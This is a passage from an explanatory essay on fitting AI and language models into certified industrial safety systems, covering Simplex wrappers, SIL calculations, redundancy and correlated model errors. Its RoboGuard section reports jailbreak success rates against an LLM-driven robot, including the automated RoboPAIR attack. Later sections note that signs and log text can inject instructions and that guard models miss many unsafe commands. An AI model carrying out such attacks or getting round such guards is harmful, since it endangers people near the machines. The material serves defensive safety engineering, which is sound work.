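The design descends from the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system was running. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that does not have to be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

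Deciding when to return control to the model is harder for the monitor than switching to the safe controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. They added a way to switch back, and retrained the neural controller while the safe controller was in charge so that it would be less likely to repeat the mistake. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable before the monitor hands control back. At the reactor, if the model regained control as soon as the pressure fell below 20 bar, it might repeat whatever had raised the pressure, and control would keep switching back and forth between the two controllers.

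Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. ASTM International has a standard practice for it, F3269, which Winther and Fredriksen describe as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions too complex to assure beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a single predefined manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

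Engineers differ on which parts then need proof. Some extensively verify the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback so that the advanced controller needs no verification. Others do not assume that the fallback is safe either. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation. In such designs, the system always holds a recent plan that the checker has found to be safe, and can revert to it at any time. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevent collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

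This second approach could in principle let a language model propose the fallback as well as the normal action. But the checker must then predict where each plan leads, so the proof is only as reliable as the checker's mathematical description of the aircraft or the reactor. Engineers can describe an aircraft's motion well, but a reactor whose raw material varies from batch to batch is harder to describe. For most plants, a fixed fallback would be easier to certify.

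### The three patterns in TR 5469

TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, contains three architectural patterns. Egawa and Mariani summarised them while the report was still a draft.

| Pattern | How it works | When it applies | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | A detector switches to a simple function without AI when conditions become unsafe | A safe backup exists, even if it performs worse or only stops the machine | The old control loop takes over, or the feed shuts off |
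| Supervision | A supervisor confines the AI to a safe subset of actions | Engineers can work out that subset, in advance or during operation | The cooling flow can't go below 55 per cent |
| Redundancy | Several AI components feed a voter, with a safety reserve | Neither a backup nor a set of limits is available | Several models vote on the flow |

Redundancy is the last resort of the three patterns, and the only one in which safety depends on the models themselves, since voting helps only if they do not all fail together. The reactor has a safe backup and known limits, so its designers have no reason to use redundancy. They can combine the other two patterns by limiting the flow and adding a trip in case the limits are not enough.

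### What has to be true for a wrapper to work

According to Winther and Fredriksen, a company must support three claims when the wrapper is the only protection: the monitor transfers control before the system enters an unsafe state; the fallback, once in control, avoids that state; and neither the AI nor the monitor can make the fallback fail. All three claims assume that the hazard can be written as a rule about quantities that instruments measure, which is easy for a limit such as "the pressure must stay below 20 bar".

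The first claim is that the trip acts fast enough. Suppose the trip's limit is 20 bar, the relief valve opens at 24 bar, and the trip needs four seconds to sense the rise, close its valve and stop the pressure climbing. If the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar per second, it peaks at 22 bar and the relief valve stays shut. If the model could make it rise by 2 bar per second, for instance by opening the feed wide while cutting the cooling, the pressure would reach 28 bar unless the relief valve opened. The trip would then be useless as a separate layer even when working as designed, and its designers would have to lower its limit or restrict how fast the model can move the valves.

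The fallback has to be safe from every state that the envelope permits, and a model can bring a plant into states that its old control loop never reached. In a reactor that receives its feed gradually, for example, too much cooling can be as dangerous as too little. The reaction slows down, and unreacted material builds up while the pressure and temperature look normal. If the mixture later warms, the accumulated material reacts all at once, and by then shutting off the feed won't stop it. Someone who designed the trip for an ordinary control loop may have had no reason to consider this. If a model controls the reactor, the envelope also needs a minimum temperature or a limit on how much unreacted feed the vessel may contain.

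To meet the third claim, engineers have to prevent the model from affecting the checker's program, sensors and limits. The checker should run on separate hardware that the model cannot write to. The separation also has to cover indirect effects. If the model adjusts the feed with the same valve that the trip closes, the constant small movements may wear out the valve. If the model also schedules maintenance, it can affect how soon someone finds a drifting transmitter.

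Sensors are the weak point wherever a machine has to recognise the hazard. A pressure transmitter needs no AI, but the checker in a car needs the pedestrian's location, which usually comes from a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex design for running such systems but warns against treating uncertain perceptions as established facts. The perception component should report how uncertain its output is, under what conditions that output holds, and when it has no answer, so that the checker can respond to "unknown" by slowing down. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception itself, and uses different algorithms or kinds of sensor because copies of one learned component share its faults.

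*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) works through an example of a monitor that uses machine learning in one of its sensors but not in its *guards*, the parts that apply the rules. Machine learning is kept out of the guards because they need more assurance than the sensor, and learning might make their behaviour unverifiable. This is sensible, but even a well-verified guard will let the machine move if the sensor mistakenly reports that no person is present.

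### The reactor with a model at the controls

Even if all of these conditions hold, the SIL the checker needs still depends on how often the model causes a dangerous excursion. The old control loop failed dangerously once in ten years, and a SIL 1 trip was enough. If the model causes a dangerous excursion once a month, the trip has to act 12 times a year. That puts it in high demand mode, where the relevant measure is its dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

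The company still tolerates 0.00002 bursts a year, and the relief valve still fails on one demand in 100. The trip may therefore fail dangerously up to 0.00002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.002 times a year. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band.

This calculation counts one demand on the relief valve for each dangerous failure of the trip. It assumes that the operators notice when the relief valve opens and keep the reactor shut down until they have repaired the trip. If they restarted the reactor with the trip still broken, the relief valve would have to open every month, and the vessel would burst more often than the company tolerates.

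| Dangerous excursions caused by the controller | Limit for the trip | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | PFD of 0.02 | SIL 1 |
| One in 2 years | PFD of 0.004 | SIL 2 |
| One a month | PFH of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| One a day | PFH of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

The border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 is at one excursion in five years. Once excursions are frequent, the requirement stops rising, because the number of bursts then depends on how often the trip fails, not on how often the model does. This makes a wrapper attractive, since a company that installs the SIL 2 trip doesn't have to prove any failure rate for the model. The company must still show that the trip can handle every kind of excursion the model might cause, including fast ones and cold ones. It must also check that the valve can withstand the extra use, since a failure rate measured on valves that close once a year may not hold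 for one that closes every day.

But the model gets no credit, because all the risk reduction comes from the trip and the relief valve. The trip has also become harder to build. For example, a single complex controller now needs a safe failure fraction of 90 per cent instead of 60, and the software tests have to run every statement. The model's savings in energy or raw material have to cover the added cost.

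The company also has to pay for the shutdowns. Winther and Fredriksen argue that, behind an independent safety function, an AI's mistakes become a problem of reliability rather than safety, because each one stops the plant instead of harming someone. Twelve shutdowns a year would be intolerable for many plants. They propose keeping the old control logic and adding a monitor that, in every cycle, selects either the AI or the old logic to control the next one. The old logic takes over well before the trip has to act. Neither the old logic nor the monitor needs certification as long as the trip remains independent of both, but the company must show that the new parts can't interfere with the trip.

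This arrangement could considerably reduce the number of shutdowns without lowering the SIL the trip needs. The monitor belongs to the ordinary control system, so IEC 61511 caps its risk reduction credit at a factor of 10. In the SIL calculation, 1.2 excursions a year would still reach the trip, which would remain in high demand mode and need SIL 2.

Some plants have no independent trip because safety is part of the control logic. The monitor and the old logic must together carry the whole safety function at the SIL the hazard requires. Winther and Fredriksen consider this viable in many cases, provided the process changes slowly enough for the switch to the old logic to happen in time.

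### RoboGuard

Researchers have built wrappers for systems much less predictable than a reactor. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RoboGuard, which was put around a wheeled robot whose planner runs on GPT-4o. Its designers give it general rules in ordinary language: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. The robot keeps a map that lists regions, objects and people. RoboGuard works in two stages.

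In the first stage, a second instance of GPT-4o reads the rules and the map, reasons step by step, and translates the rules into constraints in temporal logic, a mathematical notation for what must happen, or never happen, over time. "Do not harm humans" might become "never go to region 2" if a person is standing in that region. This instance never receives the user's instructions, so a user can't use them to influence the constraints. In the second stage, a conventional program checks the planner's proposed steps against the constraints. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program substitutes one that does.

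The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They worded the request for each behaviour in ten ways and ran each wording in three simulated environments, for 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack was RoboPAIR, an automated method that rewrites a request until the robot's planner complies.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
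|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted to the guarded robot's inputs and outputs | not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to the guard's constraints and the map | not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard also let the robot complete all ten kinds of harmless task. On a physical robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. By the zero-failure rule, 35 trials support at best a failure probability below about 8 per cent, and these trials used rewordings of the same seven behaviours.

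The improvement is large, but some failures remain. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints it is given, so all the remaining failures came from the first stage, when the model left out a constraint or wrote the wrong one. In some trials, it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time when the model reasoned before writing the constraints and 12.8 per cent when it did not.

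A certifier could probably assess the second stage much like any other safety software. The first stage puts a language model inside the safety function, with all the difficulties that brings. This stage also depends entirely on the map. In one demonstration, the robot was ordered to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore and added a constraint only once the robot had detected someone. RoboGuard could not have protected a person whom the robot's sensors missed.

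### Industrial robots and cars

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS surrounded the AI for Hitachi's industrial robots with conventional safeguards. Its *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that moves a workpiece while a person reaches into its workspace in various ways. A neural network trained by trial and error plans the arm's movements. An "AI Safety Envelope" of self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures surrounds the network and implements the architectural guidance in TR 5469. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) chose the measures in *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* by going through a list of things that can go wrong with such a network and looking for a countermeasure to each.

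The team ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure raised the share that ended safely, and combining them all raised it more than any one did alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the network would have been safe without it, which reduced productivity by an amount Fraunhofer IKS judged acceptable. The results support the method but fall far short of the evidence needed for a SIL. If each scenario had lasted a minute and ended safely, the test would have covered 167 hours, while demonstrating SIL 1 for a continuous function takes about 300,000 hours without a failure.

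The largest commercial use of the idea is in cars. NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which a neural network trained end to end, from sensor data to driving plan, runs beside a "classical safety stack" of conventional software. A diagram in NVIDIA's (2025) brief on Halos, its vehicle safety system, shows how the two fit together. The learned model and a modular system with separate perception, prediction and planning steps both feed a set of safety guardrails. The guardrails then send the car's controls either the learned model's validated plan or the modular system's fallback plan.

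This design applies Simplex to a car, where the fallback is much harder to build than a reactor's because a car at speed can't be made safe by closing a valve. The fallback has to be able to drive. The conventional part is therefore large. NVIDIA counts 7 million lines of safety-assessed code and more than 22,000 safety monitors across its platform. The human driver is a further layer, because the CLA is a level 2 system and the driver must supervise it the whole time.

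The European crash-test programme Euro NCAP named the CLA its best performer of 2025, out of 49 models tested. *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* attributes part of this result to the two-stack design, but its author, Kani, heads NVIDIA's automotive business and is hardly neutral. The score also rewards crash protection such as airbags, and it does not measure the rate of dangerous failures. The certificates are also more limited than the marketing suggests. NVIDIA's operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety grade, but that grade does not show whether the learned planner will choose the right moment to overtake.

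NVIDIA is moving towards models that more closely resemble language models. Its Alpamayo models break an unfamiliar traffic situation into smaller steps and reason about several possible actions before choosing one. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing Alpamayo with independent safety checks, so the company evidently expects to need the checks even if the models reason better. Safety depends more on those checks in a robotaxi, because no driver supervises it.

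### Hazards of meaning

All of these checkers work with positions, speeds, pressures and distances. Some hazards depend on what a thing is for, what someone intends, or what a situation means. A robot that brings bleach to someone who asked for vinegar may keep a safe distance from everyone on the way. The two bottles in Alt's laboratory task were dangerous because of their contents, and a checker that limits the speed and force of a robot arm would have let the robot pour.

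*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* addresses a mild version of this problem. According to the 2026 paper, run-time filters for vehicles mostly check local matters, such as whether a manoeuvre will cause a collision or leave the road, and not whether a high-level command makes sense for the whole journey. Its framework also tests whether the vehicle, after obeying the command, can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. These additional checks are useful, but they too rely on measurable quantities.

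In a plant, a model can understand a problem correctly and still recommend something dangerous. For example, it may work out that a transmitter is faulty and advise the operator to bypass the trip until someone replaces it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates the proposed action rather than the answer. The model has to submit its advice as a structured record, and a series of gates checks whether valid evidence supports the action, whether the model has the authority to propose it, whether procedures allow it and whether it is physically adequate. Only actions that pass every gate are then ranked by usefulness. Misra and colleagues state that this evaluation is not a safety certificate.

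Engineers can sometimes convert a hazard that depends on what a command means into one that a rule can handle. In the study that included the light-curtain command, Taukoor and colleagues sort commands by the evidence needed to judge them. A claim such as "the supervisor has approved this" is one of the hard kinds, because a checker can't tell from the text whether it is true. But a plant can require the supervisor to turn a key, and a checker can read the key's position. Similarly, a gas detector can replace a report of a smell, and a barcode reader can confirm which bottle a robot is holding. Each conversion covers only the case that someone anticipated, and once the sensor is installed, the certified part doesn't need the language model.

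A second remedy is to give the model fewer actions. A model that can only set the cooling flow between 55 and 100 per cent can't bypass the trip or put the wrong chemical in the vessel, however badly it misinterprets the log. Each additional action creates hazardous events that need their own rules. Engineers didn't have this problem with a conventional control loop, because it could do only one thing. The wrapper is therefore much better suited to a model that optimises a few settings than to a general-purpose assistant or household robot, which is useful because it can do many different things.

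### A second model as the guard

Since the remaining hazards are about meaning, a designer might use a second language model to check the first. Suppliers already offer *guard models*, which are trained to flag harmful text. Taukoor and colleagues gave two of them, Llama-Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3, commands for industrial machines.

| Type of command | Evidence needed | Llama-Guard 3: not flagged | Granite Guardian 3: not flagged |
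|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to bypass a protection | The wording | 34 of 87 | 2 of 87 |
| Claims approval without evidence | The wording, to detect the claim | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Asks for a value out of range | The permitted range | 31 of 35 | 8 of 35 |
| Conflicts with an interlock | The machine's state | 28 of 28 | 16 of 28 |

Granite Guardian's figures were better, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands, while Llama-Guard flagged 2. Neither guard received the machine's rules or its state, so the last two rows don't measure how well the guards could reason with that information. The rows do show what a company would get if it used a ready-made text filter as a safety check.

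RoboGuard is a much better guard because it receives the rules and a map, and its language model never reads the user's request. That separation blocks the most direct way to manipulate the model. The separation would be less complete if the map contained text from the surroundings, such as words on a sign or label, because an attacker could then get text to the model by putting up a sign.

Even a good guard model does not qualify as the kind of checker that makes a wrapper certifiable. The argument for the wrapper is that engineers can specify, trace and test the checker in ways they can't with the model it checks. If the checker is also a language model, they lack the same evidence for it. The two models may also misread the same log entry in the same way.

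A guard model can still be worth installing in the ordinary control system, where it might stop many of the first model's bad proposals before the plant acts on them. The plant would then shut down less often. But only one such layer can be credited here, so the guard could replace the monitor's factor of 10 but not add to it, and the trip would still need SIL 2.

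## Could a model be a second channel, or be allowed only to stop the machine?

When one device isn't reliable enough, engineers often add another. Each path from a sensor to a decision is a *channel*, and a *voting* rule sets how many channels must signal a stop before the valve closes. In "1oo2" (one out of two) voting, either channel can close the valve. Suppose each channel at the reactor misses one emergency in 20, a PFD of 0.05, and fails independently of the others.

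| Voting | PFD | False stops compared with one channel |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.05 | The same |
| 1oo2 | 0.0025 | Twice as many |
| 2oo2 | 0.0975 | Very few |
| 2oo3 | 0.00725 | Very few |

If the channels fail independently, the 1oo2 pair has a PFD of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so two channels in the SIL 1 band reach SIL 2 together. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the other channel. These shared failures have a probability of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the pair fails every time one occurs. Each channel's remaining failures, with a probability of 0.02, coincide only by chance, which adds 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The pair's PFD is then about 0.030, a risk reduction factor of 33, compared with 20 for one channel and 400 for two independent channels.

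Engineers call the shared fraction the *beta factor*. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, IEC 61508 lists values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for programmable electronics and 1 to 10 per cent for field equipment. At 10 per cent, the pair in the example has a PFD of 0.007 and stays in the SIL 2 band. It drops back to SIL 1 if the fraction exceeds about 17 per cent.

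Those ranges apply to hardware under shared stresses such as heat and vibration. Two copies of one language model would share most or all of their mistakes, so a second model is worth installing only if it makes different mistakes.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases.

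Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The students had been told not to discuss the work, but programs from both universities shared faults. Many of these faults came from the same misunderstandings of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers can't calculate the benefit of multiple versions by multiplying their failure rates, but they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

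Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. They failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected, and the most common mistake was again geometrical. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by overruling one bad program that had caused more than half of all the failures. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and groups of three 419 times, so voting did almost nothing to correct the shared mistake.

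*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all three.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

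A second channel at the reactor would be a model that makes decisions itself, not a program that a model wrote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors.

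That 60 per cent covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a beta factor. If a trip has only two possible outputs, "close" and "continue", only one of them is wrong in an emergency, so two wrong models always agree. The designer needs to know how often both models are wrong at once.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

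*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For two channels with a PFD of 0.05, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.0475*ρ*. The pair reaches SIL 2 only if *ρ* is below about 0.16. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models with public weights to judge true and false statements, and the correlation between their written answers was about 0.25. At that value the pair would have a PFD of 0.014, clearly better than one model but still SIL 1. The correlation also depends heavily on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, which would give the pair a PFD of 0.039.

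Buying the two models from different companies helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. For individual pairs, this share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. A designer would do better to choose two models for their accuracy, even if they come from the same supplier.

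Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and calculated that the models carried about as much information as two independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. People disagree about many of these items too, so some of the errors are debatable. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used mathematics problems with checkable answers, and all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330. That is more than twice the number predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so a designer who measures only pairs will underestimate how often a large group fails together.

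A trip has one advantage over a panel of judges, because any one channel can close the valve without anyone having to decide which model is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. If 15 models did as well at the reactor, they would together miss only 1.6 per cent of emergencies, but the plant would also stop whenever any one of them raised a false alarm.

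### Could two models earn a higher grade together?

IEC 61508 lets designers claim one grade more for a pair of components than for the weaker of the two, so two SC 1 components can support a SIL 2 function. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity* sets out the conditions. A systematic fault in one component must not defeat the safety function unless it coincides with a fault in the other. The designers must also show "sufficient independence" through an analysis of common causes. They can do this by using different methods or types of equipment, and by ensuring that the components share no power supplies, maintenance procedures or tests. Redundancy alone does not justify the higher grade for two identical devices.

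The rule applies only to elements rated SC 1 or higher, so two unrated models can't reach SC 1 together, and adding an unrated model to an SC 2 controller doesn't make the pair SC 3.

If someone did get two models rated SC 1, they would then need evidence of diversity. TR 5469 suggests eight forms, which Egawa and Mariani listed from the draft. The right-hand column below applies them to two general-purpose language models from different companies.

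| Form of diversity | Two language models from different companies |
|---|---|
| Development teams | Yes |
| Labelling rules | Only the suppliers know |
| Problem formulation | Possible, if one judges danger and the other predicts the pressure |
| Training data | Only partly, since both learn from much of the same public text |
| Hardware | Yes |
| Sensing | Possible, if each has its own instruments |
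| Self-checks | Possible |
| AI technology | No |

Diverse sensing is probably the most valuable of these, because no model can make up for a clogged pressure pipe. It helps less with models that read text, because operators would have to write everything twice to give each model its own log.

An assessor would also want to know how much the two models' training data overlap, which would require two competing suppliers to cooperate. Measurements can't fully replace that information. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. When the required reliability is lower, testers can avoid the assumption by testing the pair as one system. If at least one of the two models responds correctly to each of 299 realistic demands,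 the pair's PFD is below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however closely their errors are related. But this test supports only the PFD, and the higher systematic capability still requires the analysis of common causes.

A language model has much less in common with a conventional trip than with another language model. No wording in the log can affect a conventional trip.

### A model that can only request a stop

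A language model is best suited to a role in which it can only request a stop, added to a certified safety system that is complete without it. On the press, the light curtain and its controller still perform the whole certified function. A model connected to a microphone requests a stop if a worker shouts that the rollers feeding the metal have caught a sleeve, even though nothing has crossed the light beams at the die. At the reactor, a model could monitor the radio and request a stop when someone describes burning eyes near the feed pump, perhaps before any fixed gas detector responds.

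Part 7 of IEC 61508, an overview of techniques, has a remark that fits this role. In the 2010 edition, as quoted by Analog Devices, it says AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". The remark encourages this use but gives no credit for it, and it doesn't cancel the recommendation in Part 3 against AI above SIL 1. The remark may well remain in the third edition, since AI isn't on the list of significant changes to Part 7 reproduced in Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

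The model needs no certificate here because nobody relies on it. The risk calculation gives it a PFD of 1, as if it never worked, and the certified system has to make the risk tolerable without it. If the model catches half of the accidents that the fixed sensors would miss, the plant is safer, and nobody had to prove that figure in advance. A wrong "continue", a late answer, a refusal or an injected instruction to ignore an emergency leaves the plant no worse protected than it was without the model. An injected instruction to stop is more of a nuisance, because the plant would obey it.

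This reasoning depends on the model being unable to do anything else. For example, its output could open a relay contact in series with the machine's existing stop circuit. The model could then interrupt the circuit but not restart the machine, reset the trip, delay a stop or change a limit. Engineers would have to assess the relay and its wiring as part of the certified circuit, but not the model.

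People can also undermine the arrangement by relying on the model for protection that isn't included in the risk calculation. Workers might stop reaching for the emergency stop button because "the system is listening", or a manager might postpone repairing a gas detector for the same reason. The plant could then be less safe than it was without the model.

### What it would take to claim credit

To claim a risk reduction factor of 10 for the reactor model, the limit for a layer in the ordinary control system, the company would have to do at least four things.

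1. **Name the hazardous event.** A layer earns credit only against an event listed in the risk analysis, such as "a leak at the feed pump, reported by radio".
2. **Separate the model from the other layers.** It needs its own source of information and its own way of shutting off the feed, and whatever causes the leak must not also disable the radio.
3. **Show a PFD of 0.1 or better.** By the zero-failure rule this takes 29 realistic reports without a miss, including reports from people who are coughing, shouting over a pump or speaking a second language.
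4. **Keep the evidence valid.** The company has to freeze the model's version, test it regularly with staged reports and record every period when someone has switched it off.

A model credited with reducing risk by more than a factor of 10 needs all the evidence for a SIL, including evidence about its data. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a paper from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), requires the data behind an AI's behaviour to be sufficiently independent, diverse and comprehensive, and to have the same integrity as the safety function. It is hard to see how anyone could show this for text collected from the internet.

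Completing the four steps lets the company claim the factor of 10 only for emergencies that it has foreseen and described, and a fixed sensor or an extra stop button will often handle those better. The model is most useful in emergencies that nobody listed, but the company can't claim credit for it there because the risk analysis has no row for them.

### A false stop every week

False stops from a stop-only model would reduce the plant's production even if the model never endangered anyone. Suppose it makes one judgement a minute and wrongly requests a stop once in 10,000 judgements. A year has 525,600 minutes, so it would wrongly stop the press about 53 times a year. One judgement a minute is too slow to protect a worker whose sleeve is caught, but a model that judged every second at the same error rate would wrongly stop the press nearly nine times a day.

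The plant can at least measure these errors easily, by running the model with its output disconnected and counting the false requests. Three weeks at one judgement a minute gives about 30,000 judgements, which would support a false-request rate below 1 in 10,000 if they were independent and none was wrong. But quiet minutes resemble each other, so the trial should last longer and include start-ups, cleaning and every shift.

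Requiring two stop requests in a row would put false stops about 190 years apart if the model's errors were independent. But the odd phrase that misled the model is probably still in the log a minute later, so the model will often make the same mistake twice. Requiring two different models to agree has the same problem of correlated errors described earlier, and the plant would keep running whenever either model missed a real emergency.

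False stops are harder to tolerate because real emergencies are rare. If the model caught one emergency every ten years, operators would see more than 500 false stops for each real one. They would rightly assume that any given stop was false, and eventually someone would switch the model off. The plant would still have its certified protection, unless the same switch also bypassed the certified trip, or people used to overriding the model began overriding the certified trip too. The model and the certified trip therefore need separate bypasses, and the model's bypass should expire automatically after a set time.

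Another design would give the operator 30 seconds to cancel the model's request before the machine stops. This would prevent many of the false stops, and the machine would still stop if the operator had collapsed. The delay is acceptable for a reactor that heats slowly, but too long when a machine has caught someone's sleeve. After a few hundred false requests, the operator may also start pressing "cancel" without looking.

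### When stopping is dangerous

Even a false stop at the reactor carries risk, because the plant has to start up again and starting up is often more hazardous than steady running. If these restarts cause even a few extra pressure rises a year, the trip has to act more often, and the calculation that gave the model no credit has to include those extra demands.

What counts as a safe stop also depends on the emergency. Shutting off the reactor's feed is safe, but stopping the stirrer or the cooling pump could let the mixture overheat. A press that stops with a hand under the slide may keep crushing it until someone raises the slide. A train with a fire on board is usually safer continuing to the next station than stopping in a tunnel. Engineers therefore have to define a fixed stop sequence for each machine in advance. The model should only be able to request that sequence, and a conventional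 controller should carry it out.

Some equipment can't be made safe immediately by any sequence of actions. Knight and Leveson describe two systems of their day that ran a pair of programs and compared the results. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed, and the trains could wait. On the Airbus A310, the system that moved the wing slats and flaps disconnected itself after a short delay if its programs disagreed, so the crew had to be able to fly on and land without it, using backup procedures.

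In an aircraft, a model with authority only to stop could at most disconnect a function that has a backup, and each false request would leave the aircraft relying on that backup. If the model made one judgement a minute and one in every 10,000 judgements produced a false request, about 6 per cent of ten-hour flights would lose a working function unnecessarily, sometimes during landing.

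## Could the model be narrowed and verified, or write the safety logic instead of running it?

The designs so far leave the supplier's model unchanged and put something around or beside it. Engineers could instead narrow the model until they can verify it. Or they could keep it out of the running plant and have it write an ordinary program, which they then certify in the usual way.

### Holding the model still

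A model with a narrow task, such as deciding whether each log entry reports a smell of gas, is easier to assess if engineers restrict it in four ways. They freeze its weights, so that any change requires a new assessment. They run it on a computer in the plant, where network delays and the supplier's updates can't affect it. They limit its answers to a fixed list, such as "gas", "no gas" and "cannot tell", and they make its computation repeatable.

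The software that picks the tokens enforces the fixed list. At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. The software ignores tokens that could not belong to a permitted answer and picks from the rest. The model then can't refuse, apologise or write an essay, any of which would be dangerous if the valve closes only on command. But the software must still pick a permitted answer, even if the model's highest-scoring token would have begun a request for missing information. If the list didn't include "cannot tell", the controller would then receive a definite answer and could no longer detect that the model had failed.

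### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even with sampling switched off, so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding.

Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so the total of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

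The order of the additions changes because a server handles many customers' requests together in batches. The way its routines divide the additions among the processor's cores depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and every later token builds on that choice. So the answer a plant gets can depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment.

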